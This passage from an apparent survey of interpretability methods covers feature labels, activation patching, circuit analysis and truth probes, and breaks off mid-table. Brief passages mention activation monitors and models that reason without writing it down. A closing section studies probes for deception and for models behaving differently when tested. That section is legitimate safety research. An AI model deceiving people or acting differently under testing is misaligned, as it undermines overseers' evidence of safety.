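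A model can also write test passages directly from examples, without a label. For *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, GPT-4.1-mini read 15 passages that activated a latent and wrote ten similar ones. Most latents in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B responded to most of the new passages. But of 1,347 latents whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 responded to half of the passages or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. The researchers see this as a fault in the latents, which miss text they should respond to. Alternatively, a latent may respond reliably to something narrower than the obvious theme, which GPT-4.1-mini could have missed because it had to guess what the 15 passages had in common.

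### Latents for reasoning

Ma and Sojoudi later ran a stricter test with other researchers. Several studies had compared text in which a model reasons step by step with text that contains no such reasoning, and had reported latents that represent reasoning. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that these texts also differ in style and vocabulary. For example, step-by-step reasoning often uses words like *wait* and *let*.

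They give a theoretical reason to expect latents to pick up such words. Sparse autoencoders are often trained with a penalty on the size of each latent's activation. In a simplified version, the penalty shrinks every activation by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. Suppose the cue word contributes a vector of length 1 along a single direction. The rest of the reasoning also contributes a vector of length 1, but it varies so much that this is spread over 100 directions, at about 0.1 each. If the penalty subtracts 0.2 from each activation, the cue's falls to 0.8 and nearly all the others drop to zero. This model is too simple to show that the same thing happens in real sparse autoencoders, but it makes it reasonable to suspect so.

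The researchers took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of each latent's most activating words into ordinary text, and activation rose for 45% to 90% of the latents. These figures are generous because they count rises as small as 0.2 standard deviations and use whichever way of inserting the words worked best. In the 14 combinations the paper covers in most detail, 23% to 66% of latents showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations).

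For each of 248 latents that the inserted words had not activated, Gemini 3 Pro proposed a pattern the latent might detect and wrote two kinds of text. Near misses followed the pattern but contained no reasoning, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opened with *Okay, the biggest issue*. Paraphrases reworded reasoning that had activated the latent. A near miss counted against the latent if it produced more than half the highest activation on the original reasoning, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5% of that activation. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three of each. None of the 248 latents passed the test as a detector of reasoning.

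However, the test requires only three exceptions in up to ten rounds, so a latent that responds correctly to 95% of texts could still fail. The share of attempts that produced an exception would be more informative than the verdict. Gemini also both wrote the texts and made the final classification of each latent. It would help to know how many latents with simpler, well-established labels, such as "dates", pass the same test. The result convincingly refutes the claim that these latents respond to reasoning whatever its wording. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a latent could mix cue words with some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning could be spread over many latents.

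### Stories written for a brain region

Neuroscientists have used the same procedure on people. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, scanned the brains of three people as they listened to 20 hours of stories. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. For each voxel, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts its response from a language model's activations on the words of the stories. These regressions can be accurate, but people can't tell from their weights what the voxel responds to.

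To get an explanation for a voxel, the researchers used the regression to predict its responses to many short phrases and had a language model summarise the phrases with the highest predicted responses, for example as "food preparation". A language model then wrote new stories in which each paragraph centred on the explanation for a different voxel. They expected a voxel to respond more during its own paragraph than during the others on average.

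The three people read these stories in the scanner. Of the 51 voxels tested, 41 responded more to their own paragraph; about half would be expected to by chance. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, and the researchers estimate that the largest possible increase was 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels.

The comparison is fairly easy because most of the other paragraphs were about quite different subjects. Paragraphs on related subjects, such as locations and directions, often activated the same voxels. So the experiment confirms the general subject of an explanation better than its exact wording. For example, Antonello and colleagues doubt that a voxel with the explanation "birthdays" responds only to birthdays, and suggest that it responds to social gatherings instead. A story about a graduation party and another about someone spending a birthday alone would help settle the question.

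They did write more selective stories for three brain regions that all respond to places. The stories for the first region included the names of locations but left out directions, which usually occur with them. That region responded more than the other two. The second region responded selectively to "unappetizing foods". The text for the third region, about spatial positions and directions, activated all three. Writing stories to separate two regions resembles using controversial stimuli to separate two explanations. Antonello and colleagues note that vision researchers have generated controversial images to tell models apart.

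An explanation chosen in this way describes how a region differs from its neighbours, which may be a minor part of what the region does. For example, "unappetizing foods" leaves out the second region's response to places. The researchers also searched for text that would activate one of the brain's language areas and not the others, and found none. They take this as strong evidence that the areas have the same function, but the failure with the third place region shows that the method can miss differences between regions.

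To find out why some voxels didn't respond as predicted, the researchers checked whether the paragraphs matched the explanations and whether the regressions predicted a high response to those paragraphs. Most paragraphs passed both checks. Predictions succeeded more often for voxels where regressions built from two different language models agreed, so the researchers attribute most of the failures to the regressions. They also warn that the method gives each voxel only one explanation, works poorly on text unlike the stories used to fit the regressions, and might produce a different but equally valid explanation with another language model. Someone studying a unit in a language model doesn't need the regression, because they can measure the unit's response to any text directly.

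### Confounds in model-written text

A language model can write thousands of test sentences in minutes, but they will share its stylistic habits. These habits do the most harm when the model writes only one side of the comparison. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a method called SASC that scores an explanation by how much more a unit responds to text generated from it than to unrelated text. In practice, the unrelated text comes from a general corpus, so a unit that responds to the polished style of model-written prose would appear to confirm any explanation. The same model should write both the fitting texts and the near misses, at the same length and with the same instructions, so that both sides share its style. The brain study comes close to this because it compared paragraphs from stories written by one model.

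A generating model also tends to name the concept in the texts it writes. When prompted for sentences with song titles, it may put the word *song* in most of them, and a unit that responds only to that word will pass the test. To check for this, a researcher can list the words that are common in the fitting texts and rare in the near misses, then insert them into neutral sentences, as Ma and colleagues did with reasoning words. The researcher can also have the generating model rewrite the fitting texts without those words.

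The stories for the brain study had a similar problem, because the instructions to the model included some of the phrases that the regression had picked out. Antonello and colleagues looked at other voxels that had the same explanation but whose own phrases were not in the instructions. Responses in these voxels rose by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 in the target voxels, so the specific phrases seem to account for some of the effect but not most of it.

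Stock phrasing makes a set of texts less varied than its size suggests. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* checked for this by finding the longest run of tokens that two texts share just before the point where the latent should activate. Pairs of generated texts shared a run of at least two tokens 27.9% of the time, compared with 18.0% for pairs of corpus passages. Long overlaps were rare, and there was little sign that the model had copied its examples. Requesting all ten texts at once produced more variety than making ten separate requests.

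Some generated texts will lack the intended property. Huang and colleagues checked theirs by hand and found over 95% valid. Most of the mistakes were in labels about spelling, which GPT-3.5 can't access directly because its input is tokens. In the sensitivity study, people saw several passages that activated a latent, then rated another passage. It was either a real activating passage, a generated one that had failed to activate the latent, or one written for a different latent, and the raters weren't told which. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. This rules out careless writing as the main reason for the failures, though the raters could have made the same wrong guess about the latent as the model.

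### Tools that turn activations into text

Some newer tools produce explanations without anyone reading examples. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers want to monitor activations directly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Some of the company's monitors are already built on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

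In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second rebuilds the vector from that description. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so a description could help the second copy while being false or misleading to a human reader. However, the researchers find that descriptions become more informative as training goes on.

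These descriptions concern the model's state on one particular text, so researchers have to change that text to test them. If a description mentions that the user is a nurse, a researcher can write one version of the conversation in which a patient uses the same medical vocabulary, and another in which a nurse talks about gardening. The description should mention a nurse only for the second version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used varied prompts, among other methods, to check their case studies.

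*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a sparse autoencoder latent's direction into a model's activations and trains the model's later layers to write an explanation of the latent. The trained model can also explain latents it was not trained on, including some from other dictionaries. Its training examples are probably existing labels, in which case it may also learn the labels' mistakes.

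The tests also need checking. A forum post, *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, compares latent labels based on such translated activations with labels based on activating examples. Both kinds scored close to chance, and the author could not tell whether the labels or the tests were at fault. One way to find out is to run the tests on artificial units whose correct explanations are known. Atkinson and Feucht report that SASC recovered 88% of the explanations in a trial of this kind, and about 67% with a lot of added noise or a restricted corpus.

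## Controlled text combined with interventions

Even if a unit is more active after *The keys to the cabinet* than after *The key to the cabinet*, and a factorial design has ruled out the nearest noun as the cause, the rest of the model might not use that unit. It could predict *is* or *are* from information elsewhere in the model. To find out, a researcher has to change the unit's activation and see whether the prediction changes.

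The simplest change is to set the activation to zero, as in the study of agreement units. But zero may be an unusual value for the unit, and setting the activation to zero removes all the information the unit carries, not just grammatical number. Activation patching instead replaces the unit's activation with the one it has on another text. The researcher can control what changes by choosing that text.

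### Patching a matched pair

Patching takes three runs of the model, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains. Here the source sentence, which supplies the activation, is *The keys to the cabinet*, and the destination sentence, which receives it, is *The key to the cabinet*. The researcher:

1. runs the model on the source sentence and saves the unit's activation at each token;
2. runs it on the destination sentence and records how strongly it prefers *are* to *is*;
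3. runs it on the destination sentence again, but replaces the unit's activations with the saved ones and lets the later layers compute as usual.

The usual measure of preference is a difference in logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count the letters in a word, expresses the result as a share:

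share restored = (patched − destination) / (source − destination)

The table uses invented numbers for two units that are both more active after *keys*.

| Run | Logit of *are* minus logit of *is* | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentence | 3.0 | |
| Destination sentence | −2.0 | |
| Destination with unit A patched | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Destination with unit B patched | −2.0 | 0 |

Patching unit A makes the model more likely to produce *are* than *is* after a singular subject, so the model uses the number information in unit A. Unit B also encodes number, but patching it alone doesn't affect the choice of verb.

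The two sentences need the same number of tokens, or the positions won't correspond. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) therefore excludes pairs whose token counts differ, which rules out any change that adds or deletes words.

The direction of the swap can also affect the result. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an imaginary circuit that completes *Nobel Peace* with *Prize*. An attention head copies *Nobel* to the position of *Peace*, and a neuron responds when both words are present there. If the other text is two random words, inserting the head's activation from the random words into *Nobel Peace* breaks the completion. Inserting its activation from *Nobel Peace* into the random words doesn't produce *Prize*, because *Peace* is still missing. A researcher who tried only the second swap would miss the head. But if the other text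 kept *Peace* and replaced only *Nobel*, the second swap would produce *Prize*.

### The source text sets the question

Patching finds the units that deal with the difference between two texts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with *The Colosseum is in*, which a model completes with *Rome*. Patching from *The Louvre is in* finds units that deal with which landmark the sentence is about, while patching from *Il Colosseo è dentro* finds units that deal with the language. Neither test would find a unit that makes the model predict a place rather than, say, a date, because a place naturally completes all three texts.

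An unrelated source sentence, such as *My sister plays the violin*, changes the topic, the grammar and the expected kind of answer at once. A unit that has an effect could encode any of the three.

Patching doesn't fix a badly matched pair. If the source word is also more frequent than the destination word, the patch also carries the unit's response to frequency into the destination sentence. The output may then change because of frequency, and the researcher may wrongly attribute the change to the target variable.

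*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two kinds of altered prompt to study how language models answer multiple-choice questions. One changes the symbol of the correct option and the other changes its content, so the researchers can test separately for parts of the model that deal with the symbol and parts that deal with the answer itself.

### The indirect-object task

Much of the experience with choosing source text comes from one task, completing sentences like *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, does this. The correct completion is the indirect object, *Mary*, and the model assigned it a higher probability than *John* in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

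The researchers traced most of this ability to a circuit, a group of 26 connected attention heads that carry out the task together. Some detect that *John* has already appeared, others steer attention away from *John*, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues switched off a head by replacing its activation with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. Averaging removes what varies among the sentences, such as the particular names, and keeps what they share, such as the grammar. They needed three different names because every sentence in the original task repeats the subject's name. Averaging over those sentences would have kept the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs to solve the task.

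Heimersheim and Nanda list several source sentences for this task, each testing something different. The destination sentence is *John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to*, and the answer is *Mary*, the second name.

| Names in the source sentence | Answer | What differs from the destination |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John, named first | the answer and its position |
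| Mary and John … Mary | John, named second | the answer but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | none | whether a name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | none | all the names, and whether one is repeated |

Another source sentence, *Mary and John … John*, keeps the answer (*Mary*) but moves it to the first position. If a head carries the name, patching it shouldn't change the prediction. If it carries the position, the patched model should predict *John*, the first name in the destination, even though *John* is the wrong answer to both sentences.

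*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that picks the larger of two numbers. For example, if the source contains 90 and 50 and the destination contains 20 and 50, the patched model gives the equivalent of 20, the smaller number in its own prompt. The activation carried which of the two numbers was larger, not the value 90. The researchers therefore measured how much a patch favoured 20 over 50, since a patch that only copied in the number 90 couldn't raise the score for 20.

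A patch can also underestimate a head's role. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name movers, backup heads began copying the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Unit B in the earlier example could have a backup too, so a zero effect doesn't prove that a model never uses a unit.

### Noise or a similar word

Some early patching studies altered the input by adding random noise to the embeddings of important words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with replacing a word or phrase with a similar one, such as *The Eiffel Tower* with *The Colosseum*.

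They first used 145 pairs of factual prompts to look for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts. With noise, the effect of patching the MLP layers had a clear peak around layer 16, which fits an earlier claim that models recall facts in these layers. With similar words, the peak hardly stood out. Across several versions of the test, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with similar words.

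The indirect-object task suggests a reason. On normal sentences, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. When the researchers replaced the second *John* with *Mary*, the heads behaved in the same way but attended to *John*, the new answer. When the researchers used noise instead, the heads attended almost equally to the two names (0.26 and 0.21). The noise therefore disrupted how the heads work as well as removing information. Restoring the heads that steer attention brought back the model's full preference after the word swap but only about half of it after noise.

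Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, since similar words gave a sharper one on some arithmetic problems. They recommend replacing words with similar ones, and using noise only when no suitable replacement has the same number of tokens.

The choice of replacement word also mattered. Swapping the second *John* for *Mary* missed most of the name movers because the first two names stayed the same. Changing those two names instead revealed all three name movers with almost every method.

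Such choices make studies hard to compare. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They showed that small changes in procedure can greatly alter how well a circuit seems to reproduce the model's behaviour, and concluded that the procedure partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. The MIB benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), now supplies a fixed altered text for every item.

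### Grammatical pairs for comparing methods

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, turned the SyntaxGym tests into pairs for patching. A SyntaxGym item on agreement has four sentences:

- The author near the senators is good.
- The author near the senators are good.
- The authors near the senator is good.
- The authors near the senator are good.

The second and third are ungrammatical. The first and fourth are grammatical, but they differ in the number of both nouns. CausalGym keeps the second noun constant and stops before the verb, so *The author near the senators* should be followed by *is* and *The authors near the senators* by *are*. Both are grammatical, whereas a BLiMP pair contains one ungrammatical sentence, so a patch can't work by carrying a signal of ungrammaticality.

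SyntaxGym has fewer than 50 items per test, so the researchers treated each part of a sentence as a slot and combined parts from different items. They removed options that would have produced doubtful grammar. This gave them 29 tasks. Each experiment used 400 pairs to find a direction and another 100 to test it.

The patch changes the activation only along that direction. If b and s are the activation vectors for the destination and source sentences, and d is a direction of length 1, the new vector is

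b + (s·d − b·d)·d

This replaces the amount of d in the destination vector with the amount in the source vector. The effect is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the patch changes the odds. For example, if *is* is 9 times as probable as *are* before the patch, and *are* is 4 times as probable as *is* after it, the odds have changed by a factor of 36, and the effect is ln 36, or about 3.6.

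The researchers compared seven ways of finding a direction. The table gives the results for Pythia-6.9B, averaged over layers and tasks. The adjusted score accounts for how well each method can make the model give arbitrary outputs unrelated to grammar.

| Method | Effect | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between average activations | 2.91 | 2.85 |
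| Two clusters (k-means) | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Direction of greatest variation (PCA) | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Distributed alignment search had by far the largest effect, but it trains the direction to change the output when patched. It can also make the model produce arbitrary answers, so a large effect is weak evidence that the model already used the direction. After the adjustment, the linear probe scored higher in all six models with at least 160 million parameters. This comparison slightly favored the probe, because the researchers reported the better of its two versions.

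Linear discriminant analysis finds the direction that best separates two groups of activations, given how much they vary within each group. This direction had only about a tenth of the effect of the one found by subtracting one group's average from the other's. A direction that separates two kinds of text well may therefore have little influence on what the model predicts.

### Psycholinguistic tasks in GPT-2-XL

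Duan and colleagues combined stimuli from human experiments with interventions on single neurons. In the gender task, the model reads a phrase containing an invented name, such as *Although Pelcra was sick* or *Although Pelcrad was sick*. English speakers associate names that end in a vowel with women more often than names that end in a consonant. The causality task uses verbs that affect whom people expect the reason to be about, usually Gary in *Gary scared Anna because* and Anna in *Gary feared Anna because*. In a third task, the model has to classify invented words such as *maluma* and *takete* as names for round or spiky shapes.

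The researchers used half the stimuli to choose neurons and the other half to test them. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the model's preference for the expected answer to estimate how much the neuron contributes to that preference. They added these estimates over the first half of the stimuli and chose the neurons with the highest totals. They then set these neurons' activations to zero or doubled them. The table gives the average preference for the expected answer on the test half, as a difference in logits.

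| Task | Unchanged | Top 50 at zero | Random 50 at zero | Top 50 doubled | Random 50 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of names | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 1.13 | 0.52 |
| Causality | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 3.47 | 0.60 |

Setting just the top five neurons to zero lowered the preference to 0.34 in the gender task and 0.24 in the causality task, and doubling them raised it to 0.74 and 1.14.

The causality result is convincing because the model clearly had the preference already and random neurons made little difference. The gender result is less secure because there were only 16 test items and the model's original preference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The neurons might also help the model choose between *he* and *she* in general, rather than specifically from how a name sounds. Testing them on sentences such as *Although the queen was sick* would help to separate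 these explanations.

Doubling neurons is harder to interpret than setting them to zero. If the neurons' contributions simply added up, doubling them would raise the preference by as much as removing them lowers it. In the causality task, removing the top 50 neurons lowered the preference by 0.56, but doubling them raised it by 2.87. Doubling may push the model into states that ordinary text doesn't produce.

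GPT-2-XL showed no preference in the shape task, and Duan and colleagues found that setting the chosen neurons to zero had almost no effect. They take this as a sign that the model has no specialised neurons for an ability it lacks. But since there was no preference to remove, this part of the experiment couldn't have given a very different result.

An intervention may also shift word probabilities too little to change the model's choice of word. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, used BLiMP pairs to find two neurons in BERT, one for singular determiners such as *this* and one for plural ones such as *these*. Suppressing the neurons shifted the determiners' probabilities but seldom changed which one was more likely.

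### Different circuits, the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether finding different circuits for two sets of text means that the model processes them in different ways. Their texts differed in word frequency, while the task stayed the same.

In their task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, after which it should predict the target. The words don't form a sentence, so their meaning doesn't help. All the words in a sequence came from the same frequency band, one of four based on word counts in the Pythia models' training text. The most frequent word in a band was only about 3.5 times as common as the least frequent.

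Each band had 703 lowercase, single-token words, and the distribution of word lengths in letters was the same in every band. Matching the lengths matters because rare words tend to be longer, and length may correlate with other properties that affect the model. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

A program called ACDC then searched for circuits. For each connection between the attention heads and MLP blocks, it replaced the activation passing along the connection with the one from an altered text. In the altered text, random words from the same band replaced the repeated five words, which removed the cue for copying but kept the frequency. If the output hardly changed, the program discarded the connection. ACDC ran three times for each condition, with new words each time, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and produced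 75 circuits.

The circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared more connections than two from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. But the search also gave inconsistent results within a band. In the largest model, the overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was only 0.385 for circuits from the same band, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands.

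To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections found in all five conditions, added the ones specific to one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the other bands.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on the same band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
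| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The added connections helped the other bands almost as much as their own. However, the gains equal the whole gap between the common connections and the full circuits, so the test may have added every remaining connection in a circuit, including ones that several bands share. Including those shared connections would make it easier for the gains to carry over to other bands.

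Two other results support the same conclusion. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. In a test that doesn't depend on ACDC, the researchers patched the whole activation vector at the last token from one sequence into another and checked whether the model then predicted the source sequence's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two sequences came from the same band.

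Whole circuits also transferred well, with one exception. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller ones.

A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules as a positive control. Depending on the cue, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt, as in the main task, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Direct interventions confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for the table. In those six, circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated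 searches on the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

The researchers repeated the main analysis on subject–verb agreement, using sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb. Connections specific to one band again helped the other bands, giving them 94% to 99% of the gain on their own band. In one of the five models, the connections had a small advantage of 1.9 points on their own band. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger here, so that pattern seems specific to the copying task.

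The one effect of frequency was that the models settled on their final prediction in later layers when the words were rarer. Comparing activations could therefore reveal large differences between rare and common words even if the model copies both in the same way.

The study covers one family of fairly small models and two simple tasks. The main comparison leaves out the rarest words because only 97 of them met the criteria. Matching length doesn't control for other correlates of frequency, such as which words occur together. ACDC keeps or removes each connection for the whole sequence, so it would miss two bands using the same connection at different positions. It would also miss two bands using different features inside the same head. Bayat Makou and colleagues claim only that a difference in structure between circuits is not enough to show a difference in mechanism.

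### Why a high score may not predict an effect

Researchers often rank sparse autoencoder latents by how closely their activations follow some behaviour, then steer or switch off the top-ranked ones. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such a ranking can poorly predict the intervention's effects.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes *In Turkey, people commonly speak* with *Turkish* with probability 0.349. Switching off the latent ranked first for this task hardly changed the probability. Switching off the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the model's activations much less. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

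One cause resembles confounding, but with two latents in place of two properties of the text. Suppose latents 1 and 2 always have the same activation, and the output depends only on latent 2:

output = 0 × (latent 1) + 1 × (latent 2)

A regression of the output on latent 1 alone gives a slope of 1, so latent 1 looks as important as latent 2, but switching latent 1 off does not change the output. Controlled text can help if the researcher finds a text on which only one of them fires. If they fire together on every text, only an intervention can show which one affects the output.

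Guo and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Texts show how the output varies over the activations they produce. An intervention can move the activations in a direction in which they never varied, and then the texts don't constrain the effect's size or sign.

Position is another cause, because many scores use only a latent's activation at the last token, but a latent can influence the answer from earlier in the prompt. In GPT-2 and two Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had an effect when switched off, even though a regression on the last token predicted almost no effect. Nearly all of these latents never fired at the last token.

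The researchers recommend using the model's gradient instead. For each token, they multiply the change an intervention would make to the activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation, then add up the results. Across four models, this method correctly predicted whether switching off a latent would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91% to 97% of the cases where there was any effect. The regression was right in 17% to 35% of them, which is worse than guessing, partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

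Latents chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than latents chosen by correlation, in every model and task compared. Choosing by gradient had a less consistent advantage over a score that accounts for dependence between latents, and that score did better on average in one of the four models.

The gradient gives the effect of a small change, so it becomes less reliable as the intervention gets stronger. It still worked well when the researchers steered by an amount equal to a latent's highest observed activation. At five times that amount, it was off by more than half for most latents, so anyone steering that strongly has to run the model to find out the effect.

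## Stimuli for truth, deception and awareness of being tested

No single edit makes a statement false without changing anything else, whereas adding an *s* can be enough to make a noun plural. For example, replacing *France* with *Spain* in *Paris is in France* also breaks a familiar association and makes the sentence less probable. Deception is harder to isolate because it depends on what the speaker believes and wants, which may not appear in the sentence. Whether a prompt is a test depends on who sent it and why. Researchers look for all three properties inside models partly because evidence that a model is safe is less reliable if the model deceives people or behaves differently when tested.

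### From a contrast set to a direction

The usual method starts with a contrast set, two groups of texts that differ in the target variable. As with grammaticality, the researcher gets a direction by subtracting one group's average activation vector from the other's or by training a linear probe. A new text's score is how far its activation vector lies along that direction.

The direction picks up every property that differs between the groups on average. Suppose that true statements add a vector t to the activations, that closely associated words such as *Paris* and *France* add a vector p, and that t and p are at right angles and have length 1. For simple statements about cities, the true group has both more truth and more association, so the difference between the averages might be

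t + 2p

Negation reverses the association, since *Paris is not in Spain* is true and *Paris is not in France* is false. The difference between true and false negated statements is then

t − 2p

If a researcher scores the negated statements with the direction from the first set, the true ones score lower than the false ones by

(t + 2p)·(t − 2p) = 1 − 4 = −3

so the probe does worse than chance. A direction built from equal numbers of both kinds is t alone, because the association cancels.

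Differences in topic, instructions or format can contribute to the direction just as association can. If every deceptive example follows an instruction to lie and every honest one follows an instruction to tell the truth, the direction also includes the difference between the two instructions.

### Probes for truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt probes for truth that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. In LLaMA 30B, the probes were right about 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a topic they hadn't been trained on, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated facts, such as *The earth doesn't orbit the sun*. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on negated facts to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein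 and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned something that merely correlates with truth, and they list candidates, such as being true and containing no negation, or being true and commonly believed.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built their statements to control for some confounds. Each set uses one simple template, such as *The city of X is in Y*, and most sets have a version with the opposite relation or with *not*. They also measured how truth correlates with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement. The correlation was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions, so truth does not always go with probable text across the sets.

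As a further control, they trained probes on text that makes no factual claim and ends in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, but worse than chance on some sets in which true statements tend to be improbable. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another scored above 95% on the Spanish translations in the two larger models, which is good evidence that those models encode something more general than plausibility.

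The evidence that the models use this direction is weaker. Marks and Tegmark added directions to the activations to make a model label false Spanish translations as true. On a scale where 1 means the model is as confident as it is about a true statement, the best truth direction scored 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B, and a direction derived from merely likely text scored 0.70. They ran this test on the dataset where truth and probability are almost inseparable, so a direction for either could have produced the effect. They also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from common belief.

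Later sets include compound statements, where a probe might use only one half. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes sets that join two statements with *and*, each independently true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so the whole is true half the time. Although the labels are balanced, a probe that used only the second statement would be right whenever the whole is true (50% of cases) or the second statement is false (29%), for a total accuracy of 79%. The researcher therefore needs to look separately at the cases where only the first statement is false.

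### Finding the wrong property without labels

Some researchers hoped to avoid these problems by not labelling any statements. Contrast-consistent search, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced, answers each question with both *yes* and *no* and trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true. It minimises

[p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

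The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. The idea was that few properties other than truth would meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can make both loss terms zero. For example, suppose p(yes) is 1 and p(no) is 0 when the question contains the word *banana*, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question, although the probabilities don't depend on the answers.

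To test this in practice, they asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added *Banana* or *Shed* at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Two simpler unsupervised methods now separated the prompts by the added word, as did contrast-consistent search from many of its random starting points, sometimes with 100% accuracy.

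Random fruit is easy to notice in a dataset, so the researchers also tried a more natural addition, a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the probes track a character's beliefs, because they might only detect whether the proposed answer repeats the word in Alice's opinion. A prompt in which Alice expresses her opinion in different words would help to distinguish these two explanations.

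Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments. A random *Banana* is uncorrelated with the labels, so using it wouldn't help a probe predict them. Labels don't stop a probe from using a property that varies together with truth, such as the absence of a negation.

### Crossing falsehood with intent

A lie is a false statement meant to mislead. If a researcher compares lies only with honest true statements, a probe could detect either the falsehood or the intent to mislead. Varying the two independently adds honest mistakes and misleading truths to the comparison.

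This example and its scores are invented. Ruth is selling a car, and a buyer asks whether it has ever crashed. In all four versions, Ruth replies *It hasn't crashed since I bought it*. The background before the reply determines whether that is true and what Ruth wants the buyer to believe.

| Background | Case | Falsehood probe | Intent probe | Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
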